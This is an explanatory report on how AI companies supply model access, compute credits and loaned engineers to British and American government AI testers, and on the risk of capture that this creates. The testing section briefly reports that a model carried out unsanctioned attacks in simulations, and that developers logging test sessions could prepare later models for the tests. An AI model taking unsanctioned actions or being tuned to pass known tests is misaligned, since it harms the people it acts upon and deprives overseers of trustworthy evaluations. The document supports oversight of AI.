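# Industry in-kind support for government AI safety testing and the risk of capture

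## Government AI testers and the help companies give them

In-kind support for government AI safety testing consists of goods and services, rather than money, that AI companies give to the public bodies that test their models. Early access to an unreleased model is the most common example. Computing time and engineers' working hours also count. Government testers look for dangerous abilities in advanced AI models, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for safeguards that a determined user can get around. They cannot do this work without some cooperation from developers, so they rely on the companies whose products they examine. Critics worry that this reliance could lead to capture, in which industry influence makes a public body serve the industry's interest against the public's.

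Two government testers do most of the work that outsiders can see: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small center in the US Commerce Department.

### The British and American testers

AISI grew out of a task force that the British government announced in April 2023 with about £100 million in funding (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical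 and biological weapons, whether they can manipulate people, and how well their safeguards hold. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By July 2026, it had tested more than 30 models and had access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026).

The American center also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most documents before autumn 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists its new priorities as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the risks of foreign AI systems. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the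 center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers take part by choice in both countries. President Joe Biden had ordered companies to share safety data with the federal government, but President Donald Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance. Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News reported in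 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

Neither tester can block a release. AISI offers early warnings and does not certify models as safe or unsafe, according to the trade association techUK (2024). The US government did use export controls to block two models in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but the Commerce Department made that decision after a struggle among the president's advisers. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier with little effect on the outcome, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

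### A pre-release test, from handover to report

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives the fullest public description of how a test runs. Some of the details will have changed since, but the tester probably still has to ask the company for something at the same points.

AISI staff write the tasks, set the scoring rules and outline the report before the model arrives, because their time with it will be short. To plan this work, they need notice that a model is coming, and only the developer can give it.

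The developer then gives the testers access to the model. AISI asks for both the version that customers will use and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also asks for the means to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal held but not whether the model knows how. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

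Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of tester access to a model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine all the internals and fine-tune the model. Outside testers often get only black-box access, which raises the risk that they miss a dangerous ability.

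AISI also asks for regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the employees who know the model best, and for the company's own test results so that it can check its measurements against them. This takes up the developer's staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as one of the two main obstacles to wider access, along with security. Companies vary in what they share. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

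Then the testing itself, which AISI arranged in 2024 as three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work, new attack strategies, some probing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attacks on the model, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

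A worrying result at one tier leads to testing at the next, but the developer's release schedule determines how many tiers a tester has time for. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's 2024 estimates, that is enough time to run automated tests but not to check the results and write them up as well, let alone follow up a surprising result in the slower tiers. Better tools may have shortened those times since then.

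Testing also takes a lot of computing power. When AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, its results improved as it used more tokens, the small units of text by which developers meter and bill model use. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays this finding and its implication that defenders must outspend attackers to stay secure. A tester with a small budget can therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI and the developers seldom disclose who pays for the tokens used in pre-release tests.

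AISI also wants a guarantee that the company will not log the test sessions, because a developer that had the questions could prepare its next model for them, deliberately or not.

After testing, the tester reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to fix problems before release. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. To check a fix, the tester needs access again, which is also at the developer's discretion. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first test. The last step is publication. AISI still publishes its results, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. CAISSI has released no model assessments since the administration stopped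 it from doing so in June 2026.

### Budgets and staff

DSIT (2025) planned a budget for AISI of £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives only the total, so the new annual budget is not yet clear.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer gives a figure of about $15 million. Both are right, but Transformer's figure includes part of a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms. The center also has a $10 million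 loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Half of the loan falls in this year, bringing the total to $15 million. AP's figure is the better guide to what the center can count on from year to year, and Transformer's to what it can spend now.

The comparison with Britain depends on which figures are used. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American appropriation. Transformer's ratio of "almost six times" is consistent with comparing the £66 million for 2025/26 with $15 million. Neither ratio includes the extra £120 million.

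AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Less information is public about CAISSI's staffing, but Transformer reports that AISI has over three times as many people. That would put CAISSI at around thirty if both counts cover the same kind of employee. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISSI could use more resources and that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies.

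### Four kinds of help

Developers routinely give government testers access to their models, which every pre-release test requires. They usually also provide some information about the model and some of their employees' time. Model access is the only kind of help that a government cannot buy elsewhere, however large its budget, because an unreleased model has a single owner.

Compute, the processing power used to run or train AI models, is different because governments can buy it on the open market. Companies sometimes donate it as compute credits, prepaid allowances that can be spent only on the donor's own cloud or model service. Public records show few large donations of this kind to government testers. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged up to £200 million in model credits in Britain, but the credits will support scientific work at a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI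 to detect biological threats, and will not go to AISI.

Ordinary model access includes some staff help, such as an Anthropic employee spending an afternoon explaining a safeguard to AISI. A loaned engineer, or secondee, by contrast, works for the public body for a fixed time while keeping a job, pay or a right of return at the company. Companies rarely lend staff to AI testers in this way. AISI and CAISI both often hire people who have left a developer for good, which raises a somewhat different worry about old loyalties and future jobs.

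Money is the rarest form of help companies give. Public funds cover the core budgets of both testers. A company may contribute money to safety research that a government body manages. Such a grant does not pay for testing any model, but it can still create a tie between the donor and the tester.

### What counts as capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy outcome "capture" only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This is stricter than the common usage, which often covers any closeness between officials and companies. Under their definition, a good decision that a company argued for is not capture, and neither is a bad decision that no company influenced. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because officials need the technical knowledge.

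They had rule-making in mind, but neither AISI nor CAISI makes rules. For a tester, the harmful outcome would more likely be in its findings or its testing agenda, meaning which models, risks and methods it tests, in what order and how thoroughly. It would be capture if AISI softened a finding to keep a developer's goodwill and ministers underrated a danger as a result, but not if AISI missed the same danger for lack of staff.

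Influence is broader than capture. AISI set its first priorities after consulting industry as well as academics, so companies had some influence on them, whether or not the public lost by it. A tester is dependent when it needs something the supplier can take away, which makes pressure possible even if nobody ever applies any. Both testers already depend on companies for access to models. There is an appearance of a conflict of interest when an outsider could reasonably suspect one. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold the shares after joining the institute. The sale made sense even without proof that the shares would have swayed his judgment, because much of the value of an outside test lies in other people's trust in it.

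The strict definition makes capture hard to prove, because it requires knowing what the tester would have done without the company's influence and agreeing on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and heard 14 different goals for regulation. Most of the experts did not think that US AI policy was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Their answers concern policy in general and predate most of the testing agreements now in force, so they are weak evidence about AISI or CAISI today.

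### Four positions

Views on what governments should do about company help fall into four broad groups. Some people would accept it, arguing that a tester short of compute and expertise will miss dangers it could have found. Others would accept only the model access that testers need and have taxpayers pay for the rest. A third group would make contributions compulsory, through a levy or a legal duty, so that no company can win favor by giving or apply pressure by threatening to stop. A fourth would accept voluntary help under safeguards, such as public disclosure of each gift, a ban on earmarks (a donor's conditions on how the tester may use a gift), and recusal of anyone with an interest in the decision.

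## How donated computing power works

A company can donate compute as cloud credits, free use of its models, or machines set aside for the government tester. Announcements usually give the donation a single dollar value, which may be far from what it cost the company and from what the tester would have paid for the same work.

### Cloud credits

A cloud company rents out the computers in its data centers and bills customers for what they use. A credit cancels part of the bill. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes standard terms for its promotional credits, last updated in December 2024. A government could probably negotiate better terms, but the standard ones show which conditions apply by default.

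Recipients can spend AWS credits only on services that AWS designates. These normally exclude AWS's own consultants, software that other firms sell through its marketplace, and the upfront fees for long-term plans that lower a customer's rates. A tester using credits may therefore be charged more per hour than a large customer paying cash. Recipients cannot sell or transfer the credits or exchange them for money. Credits from the AWS research program expire after a year, and AWS reserves the right to cancel any credit at any time. Once the credits run out, the recipient pays for further use. By then a tester may have built its software around Amazon's cloud, which makes it costly to switch providers.

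The donor's cost depends on how busy its machines are. Suppose a cloud company gives away computing with a list price of $1 million that costs $400,000 to provide, including electricity, equipment and staff. If the machines would otherwise be idle, the gift costs the company at most $400,000, and probably less, because it had already bought the equipment. If paying customers were waiting for those machines, the company gives up $1 million in sales.

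The tester's saving also depends on what it would otherwise have paid. A government that normally gets a 25% discount saves $750,000 when it receives computing with a list price of $1 million. Such discounts are common enough that providers often use credits as a sales tool. GSA (2025), the US government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement offering federal agencies up to $1 billion in AWS credits as an incentive to use Amazon's cloud.

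A cloud company has to meter usage to bill for it, so it knows which services a tester used, when, and how heavily. It could infer from a jump in processor use that a large test was under way, even without looking at the contents. When AWS gives credits for an agreed project, its terms also let it ask for details of progress, as far as the law allows. If the project has agreed milestones, the credits depend on the recipient completing them, which AWS normally confirms.

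Two other clauses would be awkward for a public tester. Recipients need written consent from AWS before they disclose the credits publicly. They must also keep confidential whatever they learn about AWS services, including their security. Amazon sells access to AI models through its cloud, so the confidentiality clause, read literally, could stop a tester from publishing a weakness it found in one of Amazon's own models while using the credits. A government's lawyers would probably insist on removing the confidentiality clause.

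### Free use of a developer's models

A developer can donate model use by waiving its charge for tokens or providing credits for its model service. These credits are narrower than cloud credits because they pay only for models on that service. For example, AISI cannot use free OpenAI tokens to test a Google model.

In a pre-release test, free use ends when the developer closes the tester's access, often after days or weeks. This use is hard to value because an unreleased model has no list price. The developer and tester could use an earlier model's price or wait for the launch price, but the two prices might differ greatly.

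The developer can also see much more than a cloud company would. Every question and answer passes through computers it runs, so it can read and store the whole test unless an agreement or a technical barrier prevents it. This is why AISI requested a no-logging guarantee. A tester with cloud credits can avoid the problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not for a closed model that only its developer operates.

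### Dedicated machines

A donor can reserve machines for the tester in the donor's data center or deliver them to a government building. Either way, the tester doesn't have to compete with paying customers for computing time. The machines can run any software compatible with the hardware, including open-weight models from the donor's rivals, but they can run a closed model only if its developer provides a copy.

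Donors can lend machines until an agreed date or give them outright, and a gift lasts as long as the hardware is useful. The purchase price overstates the value of older equipment, because newer processors do the same work faster and with less electricity. Whoever houses the machines must pay for power, cooling and maintenance, which can strain a small budget even when the hardware is free. But if the tester keeps the machines in its own building and its own staff maintain them, the donor sees little or nothing of the work.

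### What a large test costs

Testers give a model the same task several times because a single attempt can fail or succeed by luck. A test of 200 tasks with 10 attempts at each requires 2,000 attempts. If each attempt uses 1 million tokens, the test uses 2 billion, which costs $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. Harder tasks, on which the model works alone for hours, might take 100 million tokens per attempt. A test of the same size would then cost $2 million.

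Prices differ widely between models, and developers change them often. Many charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The prices below are illustrative averages, chosen to show the range of possible bills.

| Average price per million tokens | Cost at 1 million tokens an attempt | Cost at 100 million tokens an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 | $20,000 | $2 million |
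| $50 | $100,000 | $10 million |

One large test would use a fifth of CAISI's annual $10 million appropriation at the middle price and all of it at the highest. AISI has a larger budget and could pay for a few such tests, but it tests many models. Either body could save money by making fewer attempts or stopping each one sooner, but it would then risk underestimating what the model can do.

A donated credit of £5 million is worth about $6.7 million at the exchange rate used earlier for AISI's budget. If renting one AI processor costs $4 an hour, the credit buys about 1.7 million processor-hours, enough to run 190 processors continuously for a year. At $2 an hour it buys twice as much, and at $8 half as much. If the credit could pay for model use at $10 per million tokens, it would cover more than 300 of the small tests above but only three of the large ones.

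### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, a shared pool of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services (AWS) credits, and investment from private funders for companies working on alignment. The credits do not pay for AISI's tests. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund began with more than £15 million, but the announcement does not make clear whether that includes the credits.

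Anthropic's contribution is less clear. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that both AWS and Anthropic would supply compute, but gave no amount for Anthropic. The government's announcement lists Anthropic as a backer but names only AWS as a source of compute.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund in February 2026, OpenAI with £5.6 million and Microsoft with an unspecified amount, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund then totalled £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. The other backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funders.

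The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the fund. Applicants apply through a DSIT portal, and AISI tells them the result, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Universities, nonprofits and companies can all apply, but companies face extra terms that reflect the backers' requirements. In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

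Sixty projects won grants. One is at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is developing an AI system designed to be safe from the start. Another, led by economists at Yale and MIT, applies incentive theory to controlling AI. A Stanford group is trying to make model training more predictable. If the projects shared the AWS credits equally, each would get about £83,000, enough for roughly 28,000 processor-hours at $4 an hour. That would keep 32 processors busy for about five weeks, which is a lot of computing for a university group but very little for a company training a leading model.

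OpenAI has promised not to influence which projects win, but the Alignment Project's advisers include Zico Kolter, who was on OpenAI's board when the project began, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. The advisers have a role in guiding the fund's research focus. AISI's account of the first round does not mention them in the selection of grants. This is also relevant to Bengio, who advises the fund while LawZero receives money from it.

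If OpenAI withdrew, AISI would have less to give to outside researchers, but its own testing budget would not change. The fund therefore makes AISI less dependent on OpenAI than a gift to its testing teams would. It still ties AISI to a company whose models it tests, because OpenAI's contribution enlarges a program that AISI manages.

### The Genesis Mission pledges

A much larger set of donations supports science in general. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to apply AI to scientific research. On October 8, 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to it. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. AMP and Emerald AI pledged $100 million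 each, and AWS, Armada, Crusoe and Micron pledged $50 million each.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for $500 million of this, 50 times what Congress gives CAISSI in a year. The stated purpose is research by more than 15 federal agencies in fields such as energy, health and space. One of the agencies is NIST, where CAISSI began. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes NIST's part as work on manufacturing and cybersecurity. The pledges show that developers will give the government very large amounts of compute, but they are not evidence that anyone has offered CAISSI the same.

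The headline figure is also a poor guide to how much computing scientists will get. The Vanguard USA notes that the White House fact sheet omits the delivery period for the credits, their split among agencies, and the method used to value them. Some companies have provided some of these details. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's $1 billion covers five years and is spread across university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government. CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI* reports that Anthropic's $150 million pledge covers three years of access to its Claude models and credits for using them. Spread evenly, Nvidia's pledge would come to $200 million a year and Anthropic's to $50 million.

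Nobody has explained how the companies will reserve machines for scientists. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* raises this problem, noting that demand for computing is high and prices are lucrative. A credit lowers its holder's bill but does not guarantee that a machine will be available. Prompt access could matter more than the discount to a tester who has a week to examine a model before release.

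Amazon's donations of computing credits can resemble rebates. Under AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives*, an agency must already have a contract that covers AWS services. Once the agency certifies that it has reached certain milestones in moving to the cloud or modernizing its systems, AWS adds the credits to its account the following month. AWS also helps participants in its energy and defense programs develop their project proposals. This gives the vendor an early say in the work, though it may help simply because it knows best how to use its own machines. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives a commercial reason for the wider generosity, saying that companies invest first and revenue follows.

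### Donations to government testers

Amazon also made the clearest public pledge of compute to a government tester. In February 2024, NIST (2024) named it among the first members of a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. When it joined, Amazon promised the institute $5 million in compute credits, equal to half the institute's annual appropriation.

The credits were for developing tools and methods that organizations could use to evaluate their own models. Amazon said it was especially interested in methods for very large models and in pre-release tests for risks in particular fields. This purpose is closer to CAISI's work than that of the Alignment Project or the Genesis Mission. But the credits did not fund a test of a named product, and the consortium does not evaluate commercial products at all. AWS later wrote that it "is contributing" the $5 million,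 so it is unclear how much the institute had received by then.

Free use of models during tests could be worth more than Amazon's whole pledge. If a developer waived its token charges for three of the large tests in the example above, the support would be worth $6 million. The agreements that NIST announced with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Outsiders cannot tell how much free use CAISI or AISI receives.

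New rules may make such gifts harder to see. NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium, whose members contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed paragraph and requires them to clear opinion articles and similar pieces in advance. An announcement like Amazon's in 2024 would probably now need NIST's permission.

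### American rules on gifts of compute

In the United States, Congress decides how much an agency may spend. An agency that adds to its budget from outside sources without authority from Congress breaks the rule against augmentation. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a manual from Congress's audit office, covers gifts to the government under this subject. An agency generally needs statutory authority to keep and use a gift.

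The U.S. Code's *Acceptance of gifts and bequests for purposes of the Department*, which dates from 1964, allows the Secretary of Commerce to accept gifts of property to help the department's work. The Department of Commerce's *Gifts to the Government* (2024), a checklist from its ethics lawyers, says that a gift must be property and not a service, except for travel. A donated server clearly qualifies, but a cloud credit is harder to classify. A lawyer could compare it to a gift card, which is a kind of property. However, the credit pays for a service, and AWS's terms say that it has no cash value and that the holder cannot transfer it. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *Gifts and bequests* explicitly allows the Education Department to accept donated services.

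The U.S. Code allows a federal laboratory to accept money, staff, services and property from its partner in a joint research agreement. Members of NIST's consortium sign agreements of this type, so the institute could probably accept Amazon's credits legally whether or not they counted as property.

The Department of Commerce's *Gifts and Bequests* (2009) bars the department from accepting an ordinary gift if the donor is buying a favorable decision, or if the gift would lead a reasonable person who knows the facts to question the department's integrity. Officials must consider who the donor is, how much the gift is worth, and what business the donor has before the department. They must also record the value of gifts in kind, and the Secretary must personally approve any gift worth more than $35,000. If free model use counted as a gift, the $20,000 test above would fall below that limit and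 the $2 million test far above it.

The 1964 law also requires the department to follow the donor's terms as closely as possible. If CAISI accepted a gift for work on biological risks, for example, it could not freely move the gift to cybersecurity. This is one way restricted credits can shift a tester's priorities.

Under general guidance from the Department of Commerce (2020), an agency should also usually refuse gifts from its contractors and from companies in a sector it regulates. CAISSI makes no rules, but after the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, an ethics official could reasonably treat AI development as a sector the department regulates. CAISSI would then usually have to refuse a gift of credits from Anthropic, but it might still be able to accept the same credits under a joint research agreement.

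## How engineers are lent to government testers

A Commerce Department rule requires gifts to be property, which excludes a donated engineer, so a developer needs another legal route to lend staff to CAISI. In Britain, a developer could lend staff to AISI through the standard secondment procedure. Company engineers in both countries also help with tests while staying in their ordinary jobs.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Usual length | Shares and old job |
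|---|---|---|---|---|
| British secondment | Company, which the department normally repays | The department | 6–12 months | Declares shares; returns to the company |
| NIST guest researcher | Usually the employer, sometimes with help from NIST | NIST, under a work plan | NIST decides case by case | Normally keeps both |
| Joint research agreement | Usually each side pays its own staff | Both sides, under a shared plan | As long as the project | Normally keeps both |
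| US Tech Force manager | Federal agency | Federal agency | 1–2 years | Keeps both, on unpaid leave |
| Support during a test | Company | Company | Days or weeks | Keeps both |

### Secondment into the British civil service

Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) sets out the British terms in the most detail. It covers software developers, cloud engineers and similar staff across the civil service, but AISI could negotiate different terms with a particular company.

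A secondee usually stays on the company's payroll, and the department repays the company, plus value-added tax. If an engineer's pay came to £150,000 over the secondment, the company would bill the department £180,000 at the standard 20% rate. A British secondment is therefore a fairly small financial gift. But AISI would gain a person it might not be able to hire, since developers pay far more than the government does.

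The secondee works to objectives agreed with the department but keeps in regular contact with the company, including to discuss their career before they return. This is sensible for someone rebuilding a benefits website, but it would be awkward for an OpenAI engineer at AISI, who might know how AISI plans to test the next OpenAI model while discussing a promotion with an OpenAI manager.

The rules forbid secondees from passing on confidential information during or after the secondment, and the Official Secrets Act applies to them. They must also declare their shares and any overlap between their two jobs. The department then decides what to do about each interest, so a secondee with shares in a developer would not automatically have to sell them.

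Britain also restricts the jobs that officials can take for up to two years after they leave. But a secondee who returns to the same company job does not normally have to apply for permission, because the secondment agreement is supposed to have dealt with the risks already. This exempts the most obvious risk to a government tester, an engineer who goes straight back to a developer knowing the tester's methods. Protection against this risk would then depend heavily on how carefully AISI had drafted the agreement.

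Some secondees remain partly at their companies. techUK's *DSIT tech secondees* advertised 25 part-time, 12-month placements in DSIT. Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved that department in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. LabourList's *Five science and tech priorities for the new government* (2026) relays reports that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. The move should make little difference to loaned staff, because the main rules cover the whole civil service.

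### Outside staff in the British science department

In March 2026 openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* described several placements in DSIT while AISI was still part of it. Staff came from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy; the Ellison Institute of Technology; and Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice.

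The main case involved Gilbert, a senior official who had led the government's AI program. According to openDemocracy, the Tony Blair Institute hired her and then seconded her straight back to her old job. Gilbert says the secondment came from the Ellison Institute and was a short handover while her technical team moved into DSIT. openDemocracy reported that she left again after four months to become the Tony Blair Institute's head of AI, and called the arrangement a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

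The Tony Blair Institute also paid for a policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, to spend 11 months in the department from November 2024. On LinkedIn, Westgarth describes advising on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy. The institute replied that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time.

Faculty sent a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024, and the government would not describe what this person did. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both came from other departments, and openDemocracy does not show that the secondment helped Faculty win them. A government spokesperson said ministers "make no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual ethics rules apply to every secondee.

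Faculty had earlier lent someone to Peter Kyle during the 2024 election campaign, before he became science secretary. Labour valued that help, one day a week for two months, at £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated to be about £600 an hour. Loaned engineers are as hard to value as cloud credits, and this rate is presumably closer to what Faculty charges clients than to what it pays its staff.

These cases show how easily outside staff can reach the officials who write AI policy, but they are poor evidence about testing. They include no evidence that a secondee worked on an AISI test, and none of the three organizations develops leading models.

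### American limits on borrowed staff

The Antideficiency Act, which stops US agencies from spending more than Congress has given them, forbids officials to accept voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to prevent people from working for free and sending a bill later. Government lawyers therefore allow unpaid work if the worker waives pay in writing beforehand, but only in jobs that have no salary set by law. That excludes most ordinary civil service posts.

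CAISI could avoid this problem by putting a company engineer on the federal payroll. Section 209 of the federal criminal code would then bar the company from paying for the engineer's government work. If it paid anyway, both the engineer and the company could face fines or prison.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how part-time experts can serve as "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. The ban on outside pay does not cover them, so a developer could in principle keep paying an engineer who joined CAISI for a test lasting a few weeks.

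The conflict-of-interest statute, section 208, would still apply. It bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, those of their employer, or those of a company that has arranged to employ them later. An engineer on loan who owns shares in the lending company and has a right to return there has a conflict from both the shares and the future job.

Recusal is the usual answer, and it may work for an engineer modernizing a housing agency's databases. But it would leave an engineer on loan to CAISSI with much less to do. An engineer from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models. Testing Google's models would be questionable too, since a damaging report might win OpenAI customers. The engineer could work on general methods, but the choice of method can affect how every developer's models score.

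Federal agencies can also borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with their employer. Mahmood says the Act covers staff from universities, federally funded research centers, nonprofits and similar bodies, so CAISSI could use it to borrow a professor but not a Google engineer. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for company staff, which Mahmood wants Congress to extend to AI jobs across the government.

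### Guest researchers and research partners at NIST

NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has long let outsiders work with it without joining the civil service. In December 2025, CAISI invited AI experts to get in touch and listed guest researcher arrangements among the ways to take part in its work.

The NIST unit hosting a guest decides how long the visit lasts, draws up a work plan and settles any financial help. The guest's employer can act as sponsor. NIST's standard *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* allows the employer to end the arrangement at any time, so a developer could withdraw its engineer halfway through a test. It also bars guests from projects that might involve another organization's trade secrets unless NIST approves an exception. An unreleased model almost certainly contains trade secrets, so a guest from Google would need an exception to help test one from OpenAI.

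Confidentiality is another obstacle. NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Program*, a page archived in 2008, says that guests' results are public because the agreement does not make them confidential. If that is still the practice, the guest route is better suited to measurement research than to pre-release testing.

According to the same page, anyone who wants confidentiality should use a joint research agreement. Under such an agreement, a company can supply staff as well as credits. NIST can contribute its own staff and facilities but cannot pay the company.

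The company keeps more control under a joint agreement than under a secondment. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a template, ties the work to a research plan attached to the contract. In a 2009 NIST template, the company assigns its own project team, and each side names a lead investigator responsible for the science. NIST also requires that the agreement create no conflict of interest for the institute or its researchers. A developer could probably meet this condition when helping to build tools that work on anyone's models, but it would have more trouble if the project involved testing the developer's own models.

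### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for one or two years. About 500 engineers had started by mid-November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). Most recruits are early in their careers and are not on loan from an employer.

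Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that OPM was seeking more than 100 managers on loan from partner companies. There were 37 partners by June, and MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among them, but not Anthropic.

A manager takes unpaid leave and becomes a federal employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that the agency pays the manager's salary and chooses the projects. Fortune (2025) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said managers would not have to sell their shares.

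Stock that managers had not yet received was a harder problem. Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in installments, or "vest", as long as the person remains employed. Suppose a manager has a $900,000 award that vests in equal quarterly installments over three years. During a one-year loan, a third of the award would vest, worth $300,000 at the original share price. Mahmood gives $195,200 as the top salary on the main federal pay scale in 2025, so the manager could receive more from the company than from the government during the loan.

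In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argued that nearly everyone the program wanted to recruit would have this kind of pay and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. The Justice Department agreed that they could keep it. Its Office of Legal Counsel reasoned in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the company had awarded the stock for earlier work, before anyone discussed a government job, so letting it vest on the original schedule was generally not pay for government service.

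The lawyers based their opinion on a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of business and a manager who worked on separate technology projects and did not make policy. At OPM's request, they also assumed that managers would stay out of any matter affecting their company. The lawyers advised companies to make any discretionary stock awards before choosing whom to nominate, and warned that offering better benefits to people on government leave than to those on comparable leave could break the law. They did not consider stock from start-ups.

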